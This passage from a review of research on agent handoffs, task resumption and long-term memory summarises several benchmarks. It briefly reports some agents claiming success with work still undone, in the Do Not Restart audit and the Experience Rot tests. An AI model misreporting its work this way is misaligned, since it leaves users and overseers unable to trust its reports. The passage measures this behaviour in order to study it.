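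| Files and raw trace | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |
| Files and summary | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
| Files and structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |

Any record reduced the median number of events by 20 to 59% and the total number of prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. Even the raw trace reduced both, although a typical first prompt with the trace was 87,000 characters, compared with about 7,000 for the files alone. A successor with only the files starts with a short prompt, but then rereads code and reruns tests until its history is long too. The totals don't include the work of writing the summaries and notes, so the reductions for those two formats are somewhat overstated.

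The saving in effort is well established for this setup. It persisted when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the handoffs three times each, and the raw trace reduced effort in all nine predecessor-successor pairings of the three models.

The effect on the share of bugs solved is less certain. The raw trace raised it by 6 to 15 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for all three successors. With the summary or the structured notes, only Devstral's gains were clearly larger than chance.

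Most of Devstral's gain from summaries came from keeping fixes that were already in place. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the predecessor had already fixed the bug, so the successor only had to recognize this and leave the code alone. Devstral ended up without a working fix in 14 of these 61 cases when it had only the files, but in just one when it had a summary. That difference of 13 compares with a net gain of 17 solved bugs across all the handoff points.

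At the 110 points where the work was still unfinished, successors with only the files solved between 14 and 24% of the bugs. The most helpful record for each successor raised this to between 24 and 28%. Gemma solved slightly fewer bugs with either kind of notes than with no record, but only by one or two. So the notes saved a lot of effort and stopped one successor from spoiling finished work, but there is little evidence that they helped a successor fix bugs it couldn't otherwise have fixed. This fits the CompAct-Bench result that a coding agent can recover much of its predecessor's progress from the files.

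Records seem to matter most after a failed test. The code shows that the predecessor changed something, but not which test failed or what the change was meant to achieve. When Devstral took over at these points, it solved 6 of 31 bugs with only the files and 12 with either the raw trace or the summary.

No format was best for every bug. For one bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the successor with the raw trace succeeded. For another, only the successor with structured notes succeeded; its notes named the faulty behaviour, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its partial fix. For a third, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while those given the trace or the summary succeeded. These were single runs, so luck may have played a part.

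The experiment also doesn't cover the loss of instructions like the billing project's invoice rule, which a user had added in passing three days earlier. In the experiment, every successor received the complete bug report, no user had added such a rule, and the structured notes had no field for one.

### Having the information and using it

A successor can have a record containing everything it needs and still not take the right next step. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, built HSC-Bench to test both whether the record contains what the successor needs and whether the successor then takes the right step. They gave its 1,039 tasks to six receiving models.

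In 300 of the tasks, the receiver gets a bug report and a record of another agent's first ten steps, and has to list the files and lines of code relevant to the bug. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the receiver finds the right lines without listing too many wrong ones.

The record left by the predecessor is either the end of its transcript or a *structured state* of the same length, which organizes the facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. All six models did better with the structured state, and GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.075 to 0.229. The improvement came from the information in the record. The structured state kept 93% of the relevant file paths that the predecessor had come across, compared with only 13% for the transcript.

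The other 739 tasks test whether the receiver can carry on correctly. They are synthetic and come in three kinds:

- **Conversations (205 tasks).** A user settles eight points of a project brief, for example, and later changes the colour from teal to orange and the total from 9 to 14. The receiver has to report the brief as it now stands.
- **Customer orders (386 tasks).** The receiver can look up orders and change addresses, and has to report what has happened to an order.
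- **Coding progress (148 tasks).** The receiver reports on the state of a coding job without touching any code.

Each task has between 8 and 17 requirements that a program checks. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 five different kinds of context:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
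| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Target state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The last row is a diagnostic test in which the researchers told the model the correct state. No real handoff could include this, but it helps show where the failures come from. With the full history, the model still failed 42% of the tasks, even though no information was missing. Telling it the correct state raised its success rate by another 27 points. That is roughly what the model loses by having to work out the current state from a record of past events, including which choices still hold and which actions are complete.

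By comparison, replacing the recent transcript with the full history added only 13 points. A complete history determines what the agent's belief state should be, but the agent still has to update its beliefs correctly. On these tasks, GPT-5.4 lost more points from errors in that updating than from missing history.

The size of the gap may be misleading. A model fails a task if it misses even one of many requirements. A model that met each of ten requirements 94.5% of the time, independently, would meet all ten only 57% of the time. The 57.9% in the table may therefore reflect small slips spread over many tasks more than serious confusion about the work. The scoring program also checks many fields for particular words or values. The target state probably gave the model that wording along with the facts, which would make the gap look larger.

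The structured state's advantage over the prose summary is also smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers' software cut off 284 of the 739 summaries to keep the records the same length. For the coding-progress tasks, the model that prepared the structured state also saw the names of the fields in the final report. Without the tasks affected by either problem, the structured state's lead in the average share of requirements met falls from 5.4 points to 3.0.

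The structured state raised the share of fully correct tasks by 7 to 12 points over the recent transcript for all six receiving models. But when Li and colleagues also checked whether a particular field gave the right order status, only GPT-5.4 still did better with the structured state. The other five models did worse, though for four of them the difference could have been chance. Whether a structured record beats a transcript of the same length therefore depends a good deal on what the successor has to get right.

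A successor can ignore what its record contains, as one order task shows. The predecessor had already changed the customer's address, leaving only the final report to submit. Both the transcript and the structured state recorded this. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and submitted the report. Qwen 3.5 Plus, working from the structured state, changed the address again and never submitted the report, though it did submit one when working from the transcript.

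Such repeats were rare. Li and colleagues found 19 tasks in which both records clearly showed a completed address change. The six models made 114 attempts at these tasks with the structured state and repeated the change twice, both times in this same task. They never repeated it with the transcript. The case shows that a model can redo a step even when the record correctly lists it as done.

### Completing only what remains

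An agent can safely change an address twice, but it can't safely pay an invoice twice. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through before a second model takes over. If the second model starts again, it pays twice, and if it sees the payment and stops, it never sends the receipt.

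In their method, software draws up a contract before the second model proposes anything, listing what is fixed, such as the chosen invoice and the completed payment, and what remains to be done, such as sending the receipt. The second model then plans all the remaining work without changing anything in the live system. The software rejects the plan if it repeats a completed action or leaves out something in the contract. It counts the work as complete only when the live system returns evidence of each result, for example that the receipt arrived.

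Writing the contract first matters because a check on individual actions can block a second payment but can't detect that the model never tried to send a required email. Of the 43 plans the software rejected in the tests, 25 left out part of the remaining work.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks in which GPT-5.4-mini started the tasks and GPT-5.5 took over the ones that reached a suitable handoff point.

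| Who did the work, and how | Average success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 takes over directly | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 takes over with a contract | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5 takes over with a contract and plans all the remaining work | 65.4% |
| The same, with checks on the plan and the results | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 69.6% |

Bringing in the stronger model halfway barely improved the results by itself. With the full method, the pair did about as well as GPT-5.5 alone at roughly a third of the cost. The middle rows suggest that the contract and the whole plan each helped and that the checks helped most.

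The method can't protect work that the contract leaves out. In an audit, the contracts included 62 of the 68 lasting changes the agents still had to make. The request only implied the other six. Later checks caught four of these, but in the other two cases the agent reported success with work still undone. A contract would probably protect the forty tables in the billing project better than the rule about invoice numbers, because converting a table produces a tool receipt and a remark in a chat doesn't.

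### Leaving a task and coming back

In the billing project, the agent stopped on Friday for something urgent and returned the following week. This might seem easier than a handoff, because the same agent resumed the work and could still read its earlier conversation. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of interruption on 200 programming tasks from 19 open-source projects.

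Each task arrives as a series of requests, based on how the real developers reported the problem and reviewed the solution. In the uninterrupted version, the agent gets these requests one after another. In the switched version, it gets the same requests in the same order, but works on four other unfinished tasks from the same project in between. In a typical switched session, the agent gets 22 requests and returns to the main task three times. The same hidden tests score both versions, and they score only the final code for the main task.

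Chang and colleagues removed some of the usual difficulties by giving each task its own copy of the code, so work on one can't overwrite another, and by telling the agent in every request which folder to use. The agent still has to remember what it has done on each task and which earlier requirements apply. The tasks all share one conversation, which the agent's harness may compact.

| Model and harness | Uninterrupted | Switched | Loss in points |
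|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 |

All seven agents did worse when they had to switch, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. That is about a quarter of the tasks they could solve without interruption.

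The average loss was smaller when the other tasks involved the same folder of source code as the main task (8.1 points) than when they involved different folders (14.9 points). Perhaps the agent learns something useful about that part of the project from working on nearby code. But the two groups contained different main tasks, which may explain the difference instead.

The 11.5 points may not all be due to switching. The switched sessions used 4.5 to 11 times as many tokens as the uninterrupted ones, so the agents also had to work with much longer histories and had more chances to hit a time limit. A run that ended without a submission counted as a failure. The experiment didn't include a third version in which the agent finished four other tasks before starting the main one, which would have given it a long history without any need to resume. It therefore can't separate the difficulty of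 returning to a task from the difficulty of working in a long, crowded conversation.

### What goes wrong on the return

Chang and colleagues read recorded sessions and describe two kinds of error. In the first, the agent loses track of the task's requirements or progress. In the second, material from another task gets into the main one. They give examples of both but don't report how often each occurred.

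The first example comes from Click, a library for building command-line programs. An early request set a rule for options whose default value is "true", with an exception for simple on-off options. A later request extended the rule to defaults that a function calculates. When it worked without interruption, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got both parts right. In the switched session, it added the exception to the extension but not to the original rule, and passed only three of the seven tests for the new behaviour.

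Forgetting does not fully explain this, because the agent had wrongly decided before the first interruption that the original part worked. Remembering that decision perfectly would have preserved the mistake. When the new request arrived, the agent needed to check the old part again, as it would need to check a summary or a note from a predecessor.

In the second example, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. After the interruption, the agent returned to the right folder and made the intended repair. When submitting it, the agent looked through the changes in all five folders and failed to produce a usable submission. It had passed every test when it worked without interruption.

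Chang and colleagues then built a remedy for the OpenCode harness. A router assigns each request to a task and hides most of the history from other tasks. If the router's confidence is low, it leaves the full history in place. A second component keeps a short record of each task's goal, constraints, progress and remaining work, and adds it to the prompt when the agent returns to that task.

| Version | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
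|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted, ordinary OpenCode | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| Switched, ordinary OpenCode | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| Switched, with the router | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| Switched, with the router and task records | 47.0% | 48.5% |

Together, the two components almost eliminated the loss for both models and hardly changed their results in uninterrupted sessions. The router accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests that seeing too much had hurt the agents more than having no record of their progress. But the router also shortened the prompts and changed how the harness compacted them, so part of the benefit may come from the shorter prompts alone. The smaller gains from the task records could be due to chance, since each agent attempted each session only once.

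A user could get some of the same protection by opening a separate conversation for each task. If the operator of the billing project had done that on Friday, the billing agent's context would have contained nothing from the urgent job when it resumed work. Switch-SWE measures what happens when people keep giving one conversation new work. This practice is convenient and probably common, but people can avoid it even when they have several jobs open.

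The results also show that success on uninterrupted tasks imperfectly predicts success after an interruption. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were within a point of each other without interruptions and 8.5 points apart with them. *Recovery-Bench* found a similar pattern with agents that inherit the files and histories of failed attempts. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh command-line tasks but much better when recovering from another agent's mistakes.

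### More history and changed requests

A successor with the raw trace usually did best in KC and Budathoki's experiment, whereas the agents in Switch-SWE did better with less history. *ContinuityBench* (Gulati, 2026) compared shorter and fuller records directly by interrupting GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three existing benchmarks. The agents resumed from the same environment with no record, a structured summary, or the summary and the full list of earlier actions. Average success was 41.7% without interruption and 28.0% with it.

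The summary alone did better than the summary with the full list in 11 of 18 settings. Gulati reasonably concludes that more context is not automatically better, but this count is weak evidence that more context is worse. If each setting were a coin toss, the summary alone would win 11 or more about a quarter of the time. The raw trace in *Handoff Debt* described a single short task, while the history in Switch-SWE mixed five tasks, and this difference may matter more than length.

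People also interrupt an agent to change what they asked for. The agent's memory of the task can then be accurate but out of date. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 web tasks. Partway through a task, the user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, completed about 55% of the tasks after an addition and 54% after a correction. When the user spread the necessary information over three updates, it completed 42%.

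These figures don't measure how much the interruptions hurt the agents' performance. Zou and colleagues compared the agents with ones that never received the update, which naturally tended to fail, but didn't report a comparison with agents that had the complete request from the start. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

When a user changes the goal partway through a task, the agent also has to update whatever it set up for the old one. The clearest evidence is a case in which a user gave an agent a different starting point after it had begun comparing walking and driving times to a university. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's search form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering.

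### How people resume and hand over work

Programmers also have to rebuild their understanding of a task when they return to it. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers and surveyed 414 programmers. The recorded programmers started editing within a minute of coming back in only about 10% of sessions, and they started without first looking at other parts of the code in only about 7%.

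This is similar to what *Handoff Debt* found for successors that had only files, although the studies measured effort differently. The programmers were returning to their own work and presumably remembered some of it, but most still had to look around. Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) interviewed 12 professional developers for *Theory of Developer Momentum*, which describes how developers build up working context in memory and try to keep their progress going from one day to the next.

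Hospitals provide better evidence on handoffs, because doctors pass on responsibility for patients at every change of shift. The I-PASS trial, published in 2014, introduced a standard handover for trainee doctors in the children's departments of nine hospitals. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (what might go wrong and the plan for it), and synthesis, in which the receiving doctor repeats the main points back.

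The researchers studied 10,740 admissions before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had healthier patients in the second period. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

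Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The study had no control group, and the hospitals introduced training and feedback along with the new format, so the format may not have caused all of the improvement. Still, the benefits were larger and clearer than those of structured notes for Qwen and Gemma, whose gains in solved bugs could have been due to chance.

This may be because a coding agent can rerun its predecessor's tests, while a doctor can't go back and observe a patient's night. If so, good handovers should matter most to agents whose work is hard to check afterwards, such as those that negotiate with suppliers or deal with customers over several days. The experiments with coding agents would then underestimate how much a good record helps in other jobs.

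Unlike the agents' notes, the I-PASS handover also requires the receiver to respond. The receiving doctor repeats the main points back so that the departing doctor can correct any misunderstanding before leaving. KC and Budathoki told successors to check the record against the code, but the successors couldn't ask their predecessors anything. A harness that stores old conversations could reopen the predecessor's and let the successor ask questions there.

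## Reusing what earlier sessions taught

A handoff note is needed only until the work is finished, while persistent memory is for lessons that later projects can use. Lessons from the billing project, for example, would help with the payroll move a month later.

### From a lesson to its use

A stored lesson helps only if five steps all work, and any one of them can fail on its own. The agent, or the software or person managing its memory, has to notice that something is worth keeping, write it down, find it when it becomes relevant, apply it, and replace it once it is out of date.

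| Step | What could go wrong in the payroll project |
|---|---|
| Notice | The agent repairs the malformed dates but treats them as a one-off and saves nothing |
| Write | It saves "fixed date problem" without recording which dates or how |
| Find | The note is in the billing folder, and the payroll agent doesn't look there |
| Apply | The payroll agent reads the note and copies everything at once anyway |
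| Replace | The company has changed its date format since, and the note still describes the old one |

Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) publish records of such failures in *PAST-Bench*. One agent learned how to sort incident tickets but never saved the procedure. When the user told it in a later session to apply the saved procedure and not to invent one, it produced nothing. Another agent had approved three items in an earlier session, but later left them all blocked without searching its session history, which contained the approval. Both failures look like forgetting, but the first agent needed to write more down and the second needed to search its history.

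Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, separate these causes by asking the same questions under three conditions. The agent first uses its memory as usual, with accuracy A₁. Next, software hands it the relevant entries from its own store, whatever it searches for, which gives A₂. Finally, it gets the relevant passages from the original conversations, which gives A₃. Then:

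- retrieval error = A₂ − A₁
- writing error = A₃ − A₂
- use error = 1 − A₃

If the three accuracies were 50%, 70% and 95%, the agent would lose 20 points because it didn't find entries, 25 because the entries were missing or damaged, and 5 because it misused correct information. The method can't distinguish whether the agent failed to notice a fact or noticed it but failed to write it down, since the fact is missing from the store in both cases.

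### What recall tests miss

Researchers first tested long-term memory by asking questions about past conversations. The best-known of these tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, date from 2024. According to Zhu and colleagues, a LoCoMo history averages about 9,000 tokens and has up to 35 sessions, while a LongMemEval history has about 115,000 tokens in 40 to 50 sessions. LongMemEval's 500 questions also test whether a system can combine information from several sessions, put events in order, use the latest version of a changed fact and decline to answer when it lacks the information.

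Both histories now fit easily into a million-token window, so a current model can pass these tests without a separate memory. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes current memory systems as nearly saturating tests of this kind.

A recall question also makes two of the five steps easier. When a user asks "Who is my current nutritionist?", the agent can easily see that it needs a stored fact, and which one. A real user is more likely to ask for an email to the nutritionist, and the agent has to realize that it needs a name. Zhu and colleagues tested the same facts both ways and found lower accuracy with requests, even in the earliest sessions. Most of the wrong replies looked complete but left out the name, contained a placeholder or used somebody else's name. Only a minority asked the user.

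In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) scored agents on their actions rather than their recall. In a typical task, a user agrees on a partial refund in one session, and the agent must pay exactly that amount in a later one. Agents without memory failed every task that depended on an earlier session, while agents with memory succeeded at 55 to 100% of the easiest of these tasks.

In harder tasks, a fact changed between sessions. In 55 of these, a search of the agent's memory returned the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30, partly because the search could return the old value alongside the new one without indicating which was newer. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the scoring software missed some cases in which the agent had used the value in a different format. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and old, but a brief check with Claude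 Sonnet 5 showed a similar overall pattern.

### Linked tasks

MemoryArena, published by He and colleagues in February 2026, tests memory through work that depends on earlier work. Its 701 tasks average about seven linked parts, each in a separate session. In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products that must be compatible, such as a soundbar and a wall mount for the same television. In the travel tasks, people join a group trip one at a time and ask for things like a breakfast that costs about as much as another traveller's lunch. The web search tasks add one condition per session, and the mathematics and physics tasks follow the chain of results that leads to a claim in a research paper.

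The table shows how often GPT-5 mini completed whole tasks with five of the thirteen memory set-ups in the main comparison. Letta and Mem0 are memory systems that extract and organize information, while the two search methods retrieve passages from the stored history.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
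| Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| Keyword search | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
| Search by meaning | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

No set-up averaged more than 20%, far below the near-saturated scores on LoCoMo. The zeros partly reflect strict scoring. With the full history, GPT-5 mini completed 58% of the individual purchases. If it had an independent 58% chance at each of six purchases, it would complete all six only 4% of the time.

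Some failures clearly came from memory. In one shopping task, a rule said not to combine a compact soundbar with a low-profile wall mount. The agent with keyword search didn't retrieve the record showing that it had bought a compact soundbar, so it bought a low-profile mount. The agent with the full history chose correctly.

But most of the failures would probably remain even if agents had much better memory. He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of all earlier parts, along with short descriptions of how to reach them. This raised success by about 2 percentage points in shopping, 5 in travel, 5 in web search and 16 in mathematics, where it had been 26%. In the travel tasks, agents with the full history met 48% of the requirements that didn't depend on another traveller's plans, but only 15% of those at the end of a chain of four dependencies. MemoryArena therefore shows that good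 recall isn't enough for tasks whose parts depend on one another, and its low scores don't measure how much agents forget.

Separate memory systems helped most in web search, where the histories were longest, averaging about 122,000 tokens. When the researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model completed 6% of these tasks with its full history and 35% with MemoRAG, a search-based system. In shopping, the model did better with its full history.

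### Switching memory on and off

The most direct way to test whether stored experience helps an agent is to remove it and change nothing else. PAST-Bench, published in August 2026, does this in 26 scenarios with 204 episodes. Each episode is a new session with none of the earlier conversation in its context. Early episodes in a scenario give the agent something to learn, and later ones require the same knowledge without restating it. Xue and colleagues run the later episodes both with and without access to what the agent saved, keeping the model, prompt, tools, time limits and scoring the same.

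The scenarios cover four abilities:

- **Facts.** The agent learns, for example, that outside observers may appear in a meeting summary but must not receive the original notes.
- **Procedures.** It has to save and repeat a technical routine with several steps, such as sorting incident tickets.
- **Looking things up.** The answer is in its memory from the start, and the agent has to realize that it should check there.
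- **Updates.** A user corrects something, such as moving a release freeze from 14 to 16 June, and the agent has to use only the new version.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and a safety violation reduces the score to zero. The result counts for 80% and recovery from tool errors for 20%. A run without tool errors gets the full 20%, so an agent can score 0.2 without achieving anything. The next table shows results for seven models in Hermes, an open-source harness that can save facts, procedures and past sessions.

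| Model | Overall score, memory off → on | Gain: facts | Gain: procedures | Gain: looking up | Gain: updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 → 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 → 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
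| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Memory improved every model's score in every category, but the average gain was 0.30 for facts and 0.26 for updates, compared with 0.10 for procedures and 0.08 for looking things up. Agents often worked out a procedure but left it in the old transcript, or split it into several nearly identical notes, so the later session had no clear procedure to open. When they needed to look something up, they tended to act before checking. The models also had less room to improve on those tasks because they already scored higher on them without memory.

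An agent might score higher with memory without having learned the intended lesson. The wording of a later task might give the answer away, or any similar-looking note might help. Each scenario therefore includes control episodes. Some remove the earlier information, and others add similar-looking but irrelevant notes, outdated facts or the wrong procedure. Xue and colleagues accept a gain as evidence of learning only if it is larger than these other explanations can account for.

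They also check the logs for signs that the agent saved the right information, retrieved it and used it. With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes and another harness, nanobot, both gained 0.13 overall. Hermes scored 0.64 on the log check and nanobot 0.57, so there is somewhat better reason to credit memory for Hermes's gain. The log score can't prove that a saved note caused a success. Testing that would require deleting or changing the note and rerunning the task.

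Xue and colleagues report the variation between runs for MiniMax-M2.7. Over three runs, its gain was 0.26 for facts (standard deviation 0.04), 0.12 for updates (standard deviation 0.01) and 0.05 for procedures (standard deviation 0.04). The gain for procedures could easily be close to zero. If the other models vary about as much, the five in the table with overall gains between 0.17 and 0.20 are too close to rank.

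The researchers also built a modified harness, Hermes+, which makes the agent consult its memory before planning, labels outdated facts and saves corrections at the end of a session. With MiniMax-M2.7, the overall gain rose from 0.13 to 0.15, well within the variation between runs. The gain for updates doubled to 0.24, but its standard deviation also rose, to 0.09. The score for procedures with memory on fell from 0.55 to 0.38, and the agent used about two and a half times as many tokens.

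The gain from memory can rise while the agent's work gets worse. One of the Hermes+ changes requires the agent to search its memory before it answers certain questions. When the researchers added only this change, the gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but the score with memory on fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The gain rose because the score with memory off fell even more. Anyone choosing a memory system should therefore look at the score with memory on as well as the gain.

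All the scenarios are synthetic. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 helped write them and were also among the models tested. MiniMax-M2.7 graded the open-ended answers, and its grades were within 0.25 of the human average in 33 of 48 cases. These limitations make comparisons between models less reliable, but they matter less for measuring the effect of memory, because each model was tested on the same tasks with the same grader, with memory on and off.

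### Facts that change and memories that age

A returning customer may have moved, changed plans or let a membership lapse. In *MOMENTO*, Merin, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such changes in a simulated restaurant service. In each of 161 tasks, a user with a history of earlier sessions comes back to book a table, order food or manage a membership. The agent gets summaries of relevant past sessions and has 26 tools. To succeed, it has to leave the database in the right state, give the right answer and make the right tool calls.

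Gemma 4 31B, the best of the five models, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of the tasks, but all three times on only 48%. The most common failure was a missing tool call, usually a lookup. Agents most often failed to check the user's membership status and benefits. Merin and colleagues conclude that the agents assumed nothing had changed since the old sessions. Yet the agents' standing instructions warned that the summaries might be out of date and gave membership level as an example of something to verify.

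That explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no version without earlier sessions, and the agents might have skipped the same checks for a new customer. The experiment also counted a missing check as a failure even when it did no harm. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B each left the database in the right state about 86% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues, who first published their study in May 2026, tested what happens to memory over a longer period. They simulated 50 sessions, with about 122,000 tokens of conversation in total. The user states a set of facts in the first eight sessions, and the researchers ask about them at ten points up to the last session. The model's weights don't change, so any decline comes from what the memory system keeps and what the agent makes of it. The study distinguishes four kinds of decline:

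- **Compression:** rewriting the memory removes details.
- **Interference:** similar entries crowd out the right one.
- **Revision:** the agent answers with an old version of a fact that has changed.
- **Maintenance:** a routine operation, such as replacing the model that maintains the memory, removes facts.

The following table shows how often agents still answered correctly at session 50 about facts that had never changed.

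| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Search over the complete history | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Notes rewritten to fit a tight limit | 7% | 2% | 8% |

Newer models did far better when they read everything or kept their own notes, but only a little better when they depended on a search. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy with search had been 99% at session 8. By session 50 the search still covered every conversation, but there were more similar facts to confuse with the right one, such as a cousin's library card number. In this situation, agents using GPT-4o mini rarely said they didn't know, and increasingly gave somebody else's information.

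Agents that kept notes under a tight limit lost nearly all the old facts but were the best at keeping up with changes. With GPT-6 Luna, they gave an outdated version of a changed fact only 4% of the time, compared with 54% for agents using the search. Mishra and Mishra found a similar advantage in overwriting old values. Across three kinds of work, agents completed 75 to 100% of tasks that depended on a changed fact when a new value replaced the old one in a table, and 35 to 70% when they searched past conversations by meaning. With both methods, they completed 50 to 80%, because the search retrieved the old values.

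Replacing the model can damage a memory even when the new model is better. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost fewer facts than Haiku 5.5 when it had to keep notes within the tight limit. When Haiku 5.5 took over notes that Haiku 4.5 had built, the notes lost 64 percentage points more of their stored facts by session 50 than without the change. The switch hardly affected systems that store separate entries and don't keep rewriting them.

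The simplest remedy for a history of this size is to give a strong model all of it. The losses matter more once the history no longer fits in the context window or becomes too expensive to resend. In longer simulations, though, even agents that could see the full history could almost never say how many times a fact had changed, although they gave its current version. If someone will need that number later, it is safer to keep a running count.

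### When experience makes later work worse

An outdated memory can be worse than no memory, because an agent without one is more likely to check. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the highest priority was 1 in one version of the task list and 4 in the other. An agent completed one task and then a similar one, sometimes after the service had switched versions without notice. The service accepted requests in the old form and replied to them as it did to correct ones.

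When the documentation listed the possible values but not their meaning, six models succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with experience that was still valid and 23% with outdated experience. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded 88 to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of change, but those with outdated experience still succeeded only 26 to 49% of the time. In nearly all the failures, the agent told the user that the task was done.

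The experienced agents rarely looked anything up before acting. One noticed that the service no longer listed a field the agent had used before, but used the field anyway because it had worked last time. More practice made this worse. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task and 26% after ten.

In these tests, the earlier task was still in the same conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested experience stored in memory files, reusable scripts and notes that the agent retrieved, using tasks that an agent could hardly do without it. Agents scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower with outdated experience than with valid experience, compared with 53 points lower when the experience was in the conversation. The outdated notes still helped somewhat because they also held facts that hadn't changed, such as the names of the user's review panel. So for memory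 that carries over between sessions, the experiment shows that outdated notes are worse than valid ones, but not that they are worse than no notes.

Telling the agent that the service had changed barely helped. Telling it to read the documentation raised success to 99% when the instruction came with the request and the documentation contained the answer. The same instruction in the system prompt lowered success to 29%, because agents followed it in the first task and ignored it in the second. The agents in the restaurant tests may have skipped their checks for the same reason, since the warning about old information was also in their standing instructions. The most dependable remedy was to have the agent read back what the service had stored and correct any mistakes. This raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

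A memory can also be accurate but not fit the new task. *STRATA* (2026) describes a case from ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, in which an agent retrieved a procedure for a goal that looked similar to its own but was the opposite. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. Adding links that warn about opposite goals raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7.

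Programming agents make similar mistakes. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that agents had solved without memory but failed with it. Some agents had followed a superficially similar example, and others had applied a generally good practice where it didn't belong. Notes about testing could also do harm by making agents trust quick checks that missed part of the specification. Agents are more likely to retrieve the wrong example as the store grows. In *LifeMem* (2026), memories without a clear structure became cluttered as tasks accumulated, and agents did worse on tasks they had learned earlier.

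Agents can reduce some of this harm by changing what they write down. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 playing a puzzle game in which the horizontal controls reverse between some levels. In all three runs, the agent reused the old direction in a level where it was wrong. In one run, it corrected the saved direction, but the correction was wrong in the next level and it had to change it back. In the other two, it rewrote its program so that the agent had to supply the direction each time. In the payroll project, the equivalent would be a note to test the date format before converting anything, instead of a record of what the format was.

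## Tests that run a whole project over many context windows

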